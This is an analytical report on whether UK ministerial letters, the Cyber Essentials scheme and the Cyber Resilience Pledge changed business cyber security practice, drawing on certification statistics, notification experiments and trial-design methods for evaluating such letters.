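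A firm should start with suppliers that can log in to its network and those whose failure would stop its work. A questionnaire is easy to send, but suppliers may give the answers they know customers want. A Cyber Essentials certificate is better because an outside assessor has at least marked the answers. A contract clause that sets a deadline for fixing critical flaws is stronger still, but it's hard to add before renewal, and a small customer may not get one at all. DWP can impose its seven-day limit on suppliers because it is a very large customer.

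Firms with little bargaining power can instead give a supplier access only while it is doing a job, limit that access to one system, and keep a second supplier or a manual method for anything essential. They can do all of this without the supplier's permission, and it helps even if the supplier has given false answers.

A firm that uses cloud services has to know which security tasks fall to the provider and which fall to the firm. For ready-made online software such as Microsoft 365, the NCSC expects the provider to install updates and the customer to manage who has access. For rented servers, the provider and customer typically share the patching, and a customer who assumes the provider does all of it may leave a server unpatched for years. The NCSC tells firms to get the provider's responsibilities written into the contract, or into a document the contract refers to.

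Supplier questionnaires are better evidence of a real check if somebody has read the answers and done something uncomfortable as a result, such as delaying a contract or cutting off a supplier's access. Completed questionnaires alone show very little. If fifty suppliers have answered and all passed, the firm probably didn't ask anything difficult.

### What a small firm can drop or buy in

A company of ten people with no security staff can't do all of this and doesn't need to. It has fewer systems, and the owner can usually make a decision on the spot. The table shows what is left:

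| Task | What a small firm can do |
|---|---|
| Responsible director | The owner takes the job |
| List of systems | Keep one page, including who renews the website and who updates its server |
| Ranking flaws with SSVC | Drop it and let everything update automatically |
| Testing updates | Drop it, except for the one or two programs the business can't work without |
| Old equipment | Replace it, or disconnect it from the internet |
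| Separate administration computers | Drop them, but keep separate accounts and use passkeys |
| Monitoring | Join Early Warning and buy the rest |
| Backups | Keep an automatic copy and an unplugged one, and restore both once a year |
| Incident plan | Print one page of phone numbers and first steps |
| Supplier questionnaires | Drop them, but question the IT provider closely |
| AI tools that search for flaws | Drop them |

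The most useful purchase may be one that reduces the firm's own work, such as a hosted service to replace its email or file server. A firm that runs its own server has to patch it within hours when a serious flaw appears, even on holidays. With a hosted service, the provider does most of the patching, though the firm still has to manage its accounts and settings. The firm also becomes dependent on the provider, so it should keep its own copy of important data.

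For everything else, a small firm will probably rely on an outside IT company. Adkins's company, fromIT, advertises protection for laptops and other devices from £4 per device a month. Before signing, the owner should find out whether a price that low includes a person who responds at night or only software that sends an alert. The contract should also set a deadline for dealing with a critical flaw on an internet-facing system, rather than promise to patch "regularly", and state whether weekends count and whether the provider may disconnect a machine without asking.

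## Whether warnings and rules change what firms do

Kendall and Jarvis asked for no reply in April 2026, so the best evidence of what firms did next comes from records that officials keep anyway. The most complete of these, the count of Cyber Essentials certificates, was already growing by almost a fifth a year before ministers sent any letters, and its growth did not clearly speed up after either the October 2025 letter or the April one. A likely reason, based on experiments with other kinds of warning, is that people fix more when someone tells them exactly what is wrong with their own system, and more still when ignoring the problem has consequences.

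### Certificates before and after the letters

CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) sets out the official quarterly counts up to June 2026 and separates new certificates from renewals. CyberSmart sells certification, so it gains if the scheme looks healthy, but the counts themselves come from the government. The yearly changes in this table follow from them:

| Quarter | All certificates | Change on a year earlier | New certificates | Change on a year earlier |
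|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 9,790 | +17% | 2,446 | +15% |
| January to March 2025 | 10,064 | +18% | 2,507 | +12% |
| April to June 2025 | 9,967 | +15% | 2,470 | +7% |
| July to September 2025 | 10,786 | +23% | 3,037 | +40% |
| October to December 2025 (letter of 13 October) | 11,383 | +16% | 2,907 | +19% |
| January to March 2026 | 12,336 | +23% | 3,271 | +30% |
| April to June 2026 (letter of 15 April) | 11,642 | +17% | 3,187 | +29% |

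New certificates are the better measure, because a firm that renews was already in the scheme. They rose from about 2,500 a quarter to about 3,000 in the summer of 2025, before the October letter. The attacks on Marks and Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover that year are a more likely cause. The number fell slightly in the quarter when the letter was sent.

In the quarter of the April letter, firms obtained about 115 more new certificates than the average for the previous three quarters. The number often changes by more than that between quarters, so the increase may be unrelated to the letter. Even if the letter caused all of it, that would be one extra certificate for every 12,000 or so businesses with employees.

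The April figures may miss a delayed effect, since firms that opened an account before the marking became stricter had six months to finish. The stricter marking may also have put some firms off. Renewals in that quarter equalled 85% of the certificates issued a year earlier, the lowest rate in two years, though a single quarter is limited evidence. Figures for the second half of 2026 will allow for the delay, but by then firms will also have heard about a public pledge, a discount and attacks by AI agents.

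Medium-sized firms probably had the most to gain from the April letter. They obtained 13% more certificates in that quarter than a year earlier, compared with a 24% rise in the previous quarter.

The October letter may have had a small effect on supplier contracts. Ministers had asked large companies to require the certificate from their suppliers, and firms state their reason when they apply. In the first half of 2026, 3,069 applicants said a commercial contract required it, 26% more than a year earlier, while certificates as a whole rose by 20%. Had the contract-driven group also grown by 20%, it would have been about 150 certificates smaller. Buyers may have had other reasons to tighten their contracts, but any effect of the ministers' request should show up in this figure.

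### How many businesses hold a certificate

In April, City AM's *Ministers urge cyber crackdown as Anthropic AI fears grow* reported that one per cent of UK businesses had Cyber Essentials certification, without naming a source. The government publishes only counts, so the percentage depends on which businesses are included. Certificates last 12 months, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024), so the number issued in a year is a fair estimate of how many are in force. In the year to June 2026, that number was 46,245. This equals 0.8% of the country's 5.5 million private businesses, or 3.3% of those with employees, since about three-quarters have none.

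The 1% figure may come from counting some firms twice. Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*, told Parliament that there were 54,678 live certificates in October 2025, almost exactly 1% of 5.5 million. But that total is close to the sum of the two certificate levels, and a firm needs the basic certificate before it can get Cyber Essentials Plus. Muncaster (2026), in *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*, cites a lower figure of about 35,000 certified organisations, from data released in 2025.

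Any single percentage hides a large difference between big and small firms, which CyberSmart's estimates bring out:

| Employees | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Share of businesses, June 2025 | Share of businesses, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 45.6% | 51.6% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 20.2% | 23.8% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.2% | 1.4% |

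The true shares of certified firms are somewhat lower, because one organisation can hold several certificates and some certificates belong to charities and public bodies. Even so, a large employer is far more likely to be certified than a firm with a few staff. At the latest rate of growth, about a quarter of a percentage point a year, it would take more than thirty years for 10% of the smallest firms to be certified.

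Growth like this was normal before the letters. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports a 19% increase in the year to March 2025, and CyberSmart puts the increase in the year to June 2026 at 19.6%. Growth might have slowed without the letters, but the figures show no sign of a coming slowdown.

### Early Warning and the replies to the October letter

Early Warning's membership grew by 52% over twelve months, according to techUK, which is more than twice as fast as certification. The government says joining takes five minutes, so the faster growth would make sense if letters work best for the easiest requests. But a yearly total can't show whether firms joined because of a letter, a news story about an attack, or a recommendation from their IT provider.

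The October letter also asked for a reply. A month later, over 130 firms had responded with details of what they were doing, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). The government later called this an "excellent response", but ministers had written to at least 350 companies, so well under half had answered. Companies with something good to report were probably more likely to answer promptly.

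Narayan said that the government knows which organisations are certified but does not hold data on whether they reported an incident in the past year. It therefore cannot tell from its own records whether certified organisations were attacked less often.

After the 2015 attack on the telecoms company TalkTalk, a minister promised to write to the FTSE 350 about the steps the government expected of them (UK government, *Top UK firms urged to get a cyber ‘health check’*). The government also regularly surveyed these companies at the time. Hancock (2016), in *Cybercrime*, reported that 58% of them had assessed themselves against "10 Steps to Cyber Security", a voluntary guide, up from 40% in 2013.

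That is a large rise for voluntary advice, and it apparently came before the promised letter. The figures have weaknesses, since companies chose whether to take part and described their own behaviour, and a company can assess itself against a guide without following it. But researchers could answer many of the questions left open by the certificate counts if they repeatedly surveyed the firms that ministers write to.

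### What boards say in the Breaches Survey

Kendall's department, DSIT, still runs a general survey of businesses with the Home Office. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, researchers interviewed firms between August and December 2025, starting before the October letter and finishing months before the April one. The results therefore can't show any effect of the April letter, but they are a useful baseline for the next edition.

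ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that 31% of businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, up from 27% the year before. The share had been falling for years, from 38% in 2021 to 30% in 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 cyber security breaches survey*. The survey usually covers about 2,000 businesses, so a four-point rise is probably not due to chance.

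The October letter can hardly have caused the rise directly. If all 350 recipients had appointed a responsible director the next day, the national share would have risen by less than 0.03 percentage points. The letter might have influenced other firms through press coverage, but the same newspapers were also reporting heavily on Jaguar Land Rover's closed factories, a much more vivid warning.

Other answers give little sign that senior managers' attitudes have changed. techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) notes that 72% of businesses called cyber security a high priority for senior management, about the same as a year earlier. Only 25% had a formal incident response plan, according to ITPro, although both ministerial letters asked firms to plan for an incident. Many firms evidently consider security a priority but have not taken one of the first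 steps it requires.

The figure for responsible directors is also ambiguous. Slaughter and May suggest that its earlier decline may reflect boards treating security as a shared responsibility, so the latest rise need not mean they are paying more attention. Awareness may be the more basic problem. In an earlier edition of the survey, only 12% of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government publishes annual cyber security breaches survey*. A firm can't decide to join a scheme it has never heard of, so a letter that raised awareness would achieve something even if few readers got certified straight away.

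### From a request to a public promise

The Cyber Resilience Pledge asks for much the same things as the October letter, but a company's chair or chief executive has to sign it. The UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Information Pack* (2026) attaches dates to most of its three commitments:

1. Make cyber security a board responsibility. The company carries out every action in the Cyber Governance Code, and all board members take the NCSC's training within three months and then every year.
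2. Join Early Warning within one month.
3. Require Cyber Essentials in the supply chain. Within two months the company registers for a tool that shows which suppliers are certified. It also audits its whole supply chain, has the board discuss the result, and decides according to risk which suppliers must have the certificate.

The company must also publish its signed declaration within two months and report on its progress each year. The Pledge thus adds deadlines, a public record and a signature, which the April letter lacked. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald, for example, has put its declaration, *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge*, on its website. The declaration repeats the government's wording, so it shows what the firm has promised but not yet whether it has done the work. The first yearly updates from companies that signed at the launch are due in the summer of 2027.

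Enforcement of the Pledge is weak. The government says there is "no formal assurance mechanism", although officials can check whether a company has joined Early Warning and the supplier tool, and may remove a company that breaks its promises. Signatories can require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials without holding it themselves. The government's reason is that the Pledge is meant to raise standards among suppliers.

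According to the UK government, the digital minister, Baroness Lloyd, wrote to the heads of over 180 leading businesses in April to ask them to sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge. DSIT's *Businesses across Britain sign up to Cyber Resilience Pledge* reported more than 60 signatories at the launch on 7 July. Anyone could sign, and some of the signatories were small security consultancies, so it would be wrong to infer that a third of those she wrote to had agreed.

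The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* reports that fewer than 15 of the 70 founding signatories belonged to the FTSE 350. Every FTSE 350 company had received the October letter, so at most about 4% of them had signed. Another 20 signatories were among the 39 "strategic suppliers" that provide critical services to the government, so about half of that group had signed.

The large difference may mean that companies promise more readily when an important customer asks. The department did not answer The Record's question about whether signing affects a supplier's chances of winning contracts. But strategic suppliers also tend to have big security teams and sell IT, so they may have found the commitments easier to accept. Some may also belong to the FTSE 350.

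More companies signed over the summer. The update log for the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026) lists about 68 additions by 21 August, which would bring the total to nearly 140. They include Tesco, Whitbread, Serco and Harrods, but many of the others are small IT and security firms. Almost three-quarters were added in July, so the pace had dropped by August.

For small security firms, signing the Pledge is close to advertising and may change little about what they do. Large companies may stay away because they have little to gain from signing. Jamie MacColl of RUSI told The Record that he would be surprised if most FTSE 350 companies did not already meet an equivalent standard, since many hold certificates that require more controls. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of whether firms' security is poor or has improved.

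The Pledge could make a real difference through signatories' suppliers. If 140 signatories each led 50 uncertified suppliers to get a certificate, that would add 7,000 certificates, more than half the number of new certificates in the year to June 2026. The figure of 50 is invented, but a supermarket has far more suppliers than that. If this happens, the number of applicants who say a contract required the certificate should rise sharply.

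MacColl also thought the Pledge might be a step towards regulation, because a poor response would let the government argue that voluntary measures had failed. Regulation may eventually follow, but in May, Lloyd (2026) said in *Minister Lloyd cyber security speech at the New Statesman* that the government's approach was "deliberately voluntary" for the vast majority of businesses.

### Notices that name a specific flaw

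None of these British figures comes with a control group of similar firms that received no letter. Researchers who study security notices do use control groups. They scan the internet for systems with a particular flaw, write to a random selection of the owners, and later check which owners have fixed it. The difference in repair rates between the owners they wrote to and the rest shows the notice's effect.

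An early test followed Heartbleed, a serious flaw found in 2014 in software that many websites used for encryption. For *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) emailed about half of the network operators whose systems were still vulnerable weeks after the news broke. Just over a week later, 39.5% of the emailed operators had patched, compared with 26.8% of the rest. An email from strangers therefore led about one operator in eight to patch, even though newspapers around the world had already covered Heartbleed.

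In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric, Czyz and colleagues (2016) tested what makes such a notice work. They wrote to thousands of organisations about three security problems, including industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied whom they contacted, how much detail they gave, the language, and whether the message linked to a website with more information. Sending full details directly to the network's registered contact worked best, and was more effective than passing the warning through national cyber security agencies. Most recipients still did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and a second notice did not help.

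If a reminder about a specific flaw adds nothing, as in the last result, a third general letter from ministers to the same boards may not add much either. But Li and colleagues wrote to technical contacts, who can't always get permission or money for a repair. A letter to directors might at least remove that obstacle.

Maass, Stöver, Pridöhl and colleagues (2021) found much larger effects in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. They studied German websites that used Google's visitor statistics without shortening visitors' internet addresses, which exposed the owners to legal claims under data protection law. They randomly assigned 4,754 sites to different versions of a notice, or to none:

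| Group | Sites that fixed the problem |
|---|---|
| No notice | 9.2% |
| All notices together | 56.6% |
| Email from computer scientists about privacy | 33.9% |
| Paper letter from legal researchers about compliance | 76.3% |

The best version of the warning worked more than twice as well as the worst, although both concerned the same flaw. Many owners apparently distrusted an unexpected email and took the problem more seriously when they learned it might be illegal. A letter from a UK minister has a trustworthy sender, but the April letter from Kendall and Jarvis didn't mention any legal duty that readers might be breaking, even though most of them had one under the UK GDPR.

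The 76% compliance rate is not a reliable estimate for a government letter that mentions the law, because the German owners only had to change one setting, which takes a few minutes, and the researchers gave them a free tool to check whether it had worked. Replacing an unsupported server can take a year. The experiment is better evidence about which letter to choose than about how many firms would comply.

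Governments send specific notices too. In 2023 the US cyber security agency CISA sent 1,754 warnings under its Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot to organisations with exposed devices that ransomware gangs were known to attack. It found that owners later patched, protected or disconnected 852 of the devices, or 49%. There was no control group, and some owners would have acted anyway, so the effect of the warnings was smaller than 49%. Britain's Early Warning service sends similar notices to its members.

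A notice of this kind identifies a particular flaw in a particular device, so its recipient only has to fix it. A director who reads a general letter, such as the April one, has to accept that it applies to the firm, have someone find the weak systems, and then decide which to repair first. Firms can drop out at each stage. After Heartbleed, notices that skipped the first stages led one operator in eight to act, so a general letter will probably lead fewer to do so.

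General letters have one advantage over specific notices in that they can address problems researchers can't see from outside a firm, such as a missing incident plan or a board that never discusses security. Governments should use general letters to get more firms to join services like Early Warning, through which they can receive specific notices.

### When ignoring the notice has consequences

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán, Altena and colleagues, 2019) reports a Dutch experiment that compared advice with compulsion. An internet provider had customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, malicious software that spreads through cameras, routers and similar equipment. The provider emailed some of these customers, told others nothing, and put others in a "walled garden", which cut off most of their internet access until they dealt with the infection. In the walled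 garden, 92% of infections were gone within two weeks, while the emails made no measurable difference.

The study covered only 220 customers, most of them households, and losing an internet connection is a far more immediate penalty than a possible fine in three years. No government could sensibly disconnect every firm with an unpatched server. But both groups were similar customers, warned by the same provider about the same infection, so the difference between them is unusually good evidence that compulsion can get people to act when advice does not.

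CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities offers a comparison on a much larger scale. The list, begun in November 2021, covers flaws that attackers already use and sets a deadline for fixing each one. At first the usual limit was two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. The deadlines bind federal civilian agencies, but CISA only recommends that companies follow the list.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), a report by Bitsight, which scans the internet and sells security ratings, measured how quickly organisations dealt with these flaws. About 60% of the listed flaws Bitsight observed were still open after CISA's deadline. Federal agencies were over 50% more likely than other organisations to finish on time. If the others met about 40% of the deadlines, the agencies met over 60%. A binding deadline therefore seems to help a good deal, but the agencies still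 missed many deadlines despite their legal duty to meet them.

The two groups differ in several ways besides the duty:

- CISA scans the agencies' systems and tells them what it finds, while many companies have to discover the flaws themselves.
- The agencies are American public bodies with security staff. The other organisations include firms around the world that may never have heard of the list.
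- Bitsight sees only what is visible from the internet, which is a small part of an agency's network and may be most of a small firm's.
- CISA can follow up with an agency that is late, so the comparison covers supervision as well as the rule.

Most of these differences favour the agencies, so the deadline probably explains only part of the gap. But agencies also have old systems and slow procurement, which put them at a disadvantage.

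Bitsight's figures also suggest that the list may help where it is only advice. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix others. But CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it, and such flaws usually get more press coverage and quicker attention from the makers of the affected products. Firms would have fixed many of them faster than other flaws even without the list. To measure the list's own effect, a researcher would have to compare listed and unlisted flaws that were equally dangerous and equally well known.

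### What official reviews found

In its 2016 review of regulation and incentives, the British government decided against general cyber security rules for the wider economy beyond the new data protection law. In 2022, it found that organisations were improving, but too slowly for the growing threat, and it planned to intervene more. Officials therefore had reason to doubt that advice alone was enough well before the letters of 2025 and 2026. Lloyd's description of the government's approach as "deliberately voluntary" came four years after the 2022 review.

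Data protection law provides one of the few measurements of how firms responded to a rule that applied to nearly every business. In the Breaches Survey of 2019, the year after the GDPR took effect, 30% of businesses said they had changed their cyber security policies or processes because of it. No economy-wide figure for a voluntary measure comes close. But the 30% is self-reported, and many of the changes were to written policies, which don't stop an attacker. The GDPR also came with enormous publicity and the threat of very large fines, and few future rules will have both.

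The results of the NIS Regulations are less impressive. A review in 2020 found uneven progress, and a second in 2022 found that just over half of the operators of essential services had updated or strengthened their security policies and processes since the rules began in 2018. This is a modest result after four years under a legal duty and a regulator. Some of the others may already have had good policies, but the government concluded that progress was too slow and used the finding to argue for the Bill now before Parliament.

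Neither review had a comparison group of similar organisations without the duty, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. A regulator at least knows who its operators are and can ask each of them what has changed.

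## How to judge a particular letter

A letter has worked if firms did something useful that they would not have done without it. An evaluator therefore has to estimate what the firms would have done without the letter. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's official guide to evaluating policy, advises departments to begin with a "theory of change", a step-by-step account of how the policy should lead to the result, with the assumptions behind each step.

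### From the letter to less harm

For a letter about cyber security, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Indicator | Where the data would come from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm receives the letter | Share of addressees who confirm receipt | A reply form | An assistant may confirm receipt and show the letter to nobody |
| The board reads it | Share of boards that discussed it | Minutes, or a survey of company secretaries | The discussion may have lasted two minutes |
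| The board makes a decision | Decisions with a budget, an owner and a date | Minutes and interviews | The firm may have planned the work already |
| Staff adopt the measure | New certificates and Early Warning registrations | IASME and the NCSC | The firm may want the certificate only for show |
| The measure works | Age of the oldest unfixed critical flaw, response time in drills | Scans, drills and audits | A scan from outside misses internal systems |
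| The firm suffers less harm | Serious incidents and their cost | Surveys, insurers and the NCSC | Better detection leads to more reports |

Only the last step matters in the end, but measuring the early ones shows what ministers need to fix. They need better addresses if most letters never got past the post room, and a better letter if boards read it and did nothing.

New certificates are the easiest result to count, but an imperfect measure of a letter's effect. In a 2024 evaluation of Cyber Essentials commissioned by the UK government, 35% of users said they first got certified because government contracts required it. Such firms would probably have applied without a minister's letter. Users also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the certificate, though the evaluation suggests they may have been somewhat overconfident.

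Counting certificates can also understate a letter's effect. In the same evaluation, 13% of organisations that had never held one had used the scheme's guidance to improve their security. If a letter led a firm to do this, the count would not include it. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* notes that totals of certificates issued do not account for lapses. An evaluator should therefore check a year later whether the same firms renewed.

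The Cyber Essentials application form could help to show why firms apply. In the 2025 version, which the security company Bulletproof has put online as *Cyber Essentials Willow 2025* (2025), applicants state whether they are new to the scheme and choose their two main reasons for applying from a list of eight. The list includes contracts, insurers and regulators, but not a letter from the government. Adding that option would take almost no effort. People don't always know why they did something, but the answers would at least show how many firms cite a letter as a main reason.

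Incident counts can mislead because they depend on how many attacks firms notice. Suppose a group of firms suffers 100 attacks in a year and notices 50. The firms then improve their security and monitoring, and the next year they suffer 80 attacks and notice 60. Recorded attacks have risen by a fifth even though actual attacks have fallen by a fifth. A better measure is harm that nobody can overlook, such as days when a firm could not trade.

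Asking directors how they feel about cyber security is no more reliable, because a good letter may well leave them more worried. Cyber Essentials users rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified, yet the two groups were about equally confident in their security.

### Why the April letter is hard to assess

Kendall and Jarvis published their April letter to every business in the country at the same time, so no group of firms was left out. The UK government's Magenta Book warns that it is harder to make a good comparison if a policy starts everywhere at once, has a small effect, or works gradually. All three probably apply to this letter.

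The CBI's *Building cyber resilience*, a web page from one of the country's main business groups, passed on the ministers' three main requests, so even a firm that never saw the letter could have received its message. This helps the ministers but makes the letter's effect harder to evaluate.

The letter's effect is also hard to isolate because so much else happened in the same month, including the announcements of Mythos and the Cyber Resilience Pledge. Firms that rushed to open an account before Cyber Essentials marking became stricter would look the same in the figures as firms responding to the letter. According to techUK, the Financial Times published a letter from Richard Horne of the NCSC on the same day as the ministers' letter, so even daily figures could not separate the two letters' effects.

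The October 2025 letter went to a defined list of companies, but its timing was hardly better. The NCSC published its annual review and launched the Cyber Action Toolkit the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Senior Execs Falling Short on Cyber-Attack Preparedness, NCSC Warns* (2025). Executives had also just seen the Co-op lose about £206 million in revenue to an attack. Marks and Spencer later signed the Pledge, which grew out of the October letter, but it already had reason to take the subject seriously because it had lost hundreds of millions of pounds in an attack of its own, according to The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws limited partners despite ministerial appeal*.

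Before the April letter, the UK government had already reported that the share of larger companies with Cyber Essentials had grown from 23% to 30%, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the letter's effect.

Kendall and Jarvis did not mention an evaluation in their letter, and a web search found no published plan for one, though one may exist. The best place to check is the government's Evaluation Registry, where departments have had to list their planned, current and completed evaluations since April 2024. The government says that every policy should have a proportionate evaluation. A letter that cost almost nothing may not justify an expensive study, but this letter deserves at least a cheap one because it was the government's main request to the whole economy about a threat the government called urgent.

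### Designs that could measure the effect

Ministers who publish an open letter can still test the effect of additional measures, most simply with a randomised direct mailing. Officials take a list of, say, medium-sized firms and send a personal letter to the chairs of half of them, chosen at random. A year later they look up all the firms in IASME's records. Because the letters were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average, even in things nobody can measure, such as how much the directors care about security. The evaluator has to count every firm in each group, including those that threw the letter away, because firms that read their post may be better run.

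If firms that weren't sent the letter hear its message anyway, the letter's effect will look smaller than it is. Suppose the letter raises the certification rate by 4 percentage points, but a quarter of the firms without a letter hear the same message from a trade body and respond in the same way. Their group's rate will rise by 1 point, so the difference between the groups will be only 3 points.

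Officials who are uneasy about withholding a warning from half the firms can write to all of them and vary the wording. For example, half the letters could set a deadline and, independently of that, half could mention the firm's duties under the UK GDPR. This makes four versions, and every firm's response helps to measure both effects. The German experiment on website owners found that wording can make a very large difference. A trial like this can't show whether a letter is better than none, but ministers will nearly always write one anyway, so knowing which version to send is probably more useful.

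Officials can also write to every firm but send the letters in stages, in random order, and compare the firms that have received theirs with those still waiting. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial. It suits a letter that officials want to follow up by telephone, since they can't call every firm in the same week.

The usual analysis of such trials assumes that the effect appears at once and then stays the same. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies with time* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can give severely misleading results if the effect changes over time. More flexible methods avoid the problem but are less likely to detect a real effect. A letter's effect almost certainly does change, because boards may meet only every few months and certification takes time. The gaps between mailings would therefore have to be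 long, and the last firms might wait most of a year for their letter, so staggering is better for routine letters than for urgent warnings.

If officials can't randomise, they can compare trends. For the October letter, an evaluator could plot monthly certifications among the FTSE 350 and among large private companies that did not receive it, starting a year or two before the letter. If the two lines ran in parallel until October and then separated, the change in the gap between them would be an estimate of the letter's effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the lines would have stayed parallel without the letter. That is questionable here, because attacks on well-known listed companies may have worried other listed companies more than private ones.

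One could also compare companies just inside the FTSE 350 with those just outside it, since they are much alike. But there are too few companies near the cutoff to detect a modest effect, and some just outside it may also have received the letter, because the Pledge's information pack describes the recipients as leading companies "including the FTSE 350".

It is too late to use any of these methods on the April letter, except a rough comparison of trends. The best remaining option is to examine a few dozen firms closely and look for dated evidence. If a board approved the money for new servers in March, the letter didn't cause that decision. If the board refused in February but approved in May, and the minutes cite the letter, the letter probably caused the change. This can show whether and how the letter contributed to firms' decisions, but not how many more firms across the country acted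 because of it.

### An invented trial

Imagine that officials write to 1,000 firms, chosen at random from a list of 2,000, and check certificates a year later:

| Group | Certified before | Certified a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 firms that got the letter | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| 1,000 similar firms that did not | 30% | 33% | +3 points |

The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points, or 30 firms. A press release that attributed all 60 additional certified firms to the letter would report twice the estimated effect.

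Now suppose that certification lowers a firm's yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 6%. The letter then prevents 30 × 0.04 = 1.2 incidents a year, which saves about £234,000 at the government's average of £195,000 for a significant attack. Thirty certificates at £500 each cost £15,000. That leaves about £7,300 per firm for the work needed to pass, so a letter can be worth sending even if most firms ignore it. This calculation assumes that firms prompted by a letter benefit as much as other certified firms, but they may be more inclined to do the minimum.

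The 3-point difference could also be luck. With 1,000 firms in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise. The number of firms needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average share of certified firms at the end and *d* is the difference the evaluator hopes to detect. The 16 comes from two common choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none. With *p* = 0.345 and *d* = 0.03, the trial needs about 4,000 firms in each group. With only 1,000 in each group, it would miss a real 3-point effect about seven times in ten. The result is therefore inconclusive and doesn't show that the letter failed.

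Officials could find 8,000 firms, since CyberSmart's estimates imply that Britain has about 38,000 medium-sized businesses. The FTSE 350 would have been too small for a useful trial of this kind, because with 175 companies in each half, officials could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 14 percentage points.

A better design needs fewer firms. The formula above compares the final percentages without using what the evaluator knew about each firm at the start. If no certificates lapsed, 60 of the 700 uncertified firms that got the letter became certified, compared with 30 of the 700 that did not, or 8.6% against 4.3%. Luck would rarely produce a gap that large, and about 520 uncertified firms in each group would be enough to detect it reliably. But some certificates do lapse. If 15% of the certified firms in each group lost their certificates and the same number of other firms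 gained them, the trial would need nearly 1,000 uncertified firms in each group. That is still far fewer than 4,000, so officials should write only to firms without a certificate.

An evaluator who can choose between these two analyses after seeing the results may be tempted to pick the more flattering one. This is one reason the UK government encourages departments to publish their evaluation plans, including the sample-size calculation, before they collect results.

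No realistic trial could directly measure the letter's effect on incidents. Preventing 1.2 incidents among 1,000 firms lowers the yearly rate by only 0.12 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 875,000 firms in each group, and Britain has only about 1.4 million businesses with employees. It is more practical to measure the letter's effect on certification in one study and the effect of certification on incidents in another, then multiply the two.

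The second study still needs to be done, because the insurance comparison can't replace it. Linking the list of certified firms to incident reports would be a good start, although certified firms may be better at noticing attacks.

### A checklist for the draft

An evaluator can do little with a vague letter, so officials should check four things before sending it. Each addressee should have one main action to take, a date to finish it by and a way to show that it is done, and the letter should state how the sender will follow up. The table applies this to the ministers' letter and to the one from Ofcom six days later:

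| Check | Ministers, 15 April 2026 | Ofcom, 21 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One main action per addressee | No, about nine requests for a typical firm | No, three requests, but all for the same kind of operator |
| A date | Only for the board discussion | No |
| A way to show completion | Not requested, though certificates leave a public record | No |
| A stated follow-up | No | Yes, but with no date |

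Black did better than the ministers on follow-up. She could have filled two of the remaining gaps by asking each operator to send Ofcom its risk assessment by the end of June.

The UK government has asked for a reply in such letters before. In 2013 the heads of MI5 and GCHQ asked the chairs and audit-committee heads of FTSE 350 companies to complete a security assessment, according to ITPro's *MI5 and GCHQ call for FTSE 350 cyber security clean-up*. Using later rounds of this assessment, the government reported that the share of these companies with cyber security in their risk register had risen from 58% in 2013 to 88% in 2014. But officials combined the answers anonymously, so nobody could follow an individual company from one year to the next.

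The Pledge is better still in this respect. Officials plan to check whether each company has met its deadlines, and a company that can't carry out one of the actions promises to explain why. Those explanations could be the most useful part for an evaluator, since they would show where firms get stuck.

A letter can ask each addressee to start with one action and link to a longer list, since no single measure makes a firm secure. Kendall and Jarvis could have asked firms without a certificate to apply for Cyber Essentials by the end of July, certified firms to join Early Warning by the end of May, and large companies to publish, by the end of September, the share of their suppliers that hold a certificate. IASME and the NCSC would already have had the numbers of applications and Early Warning sign-ups, and anyone could have looked up the published shares. Ministers could then have announced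 the results in October without reading any replies.
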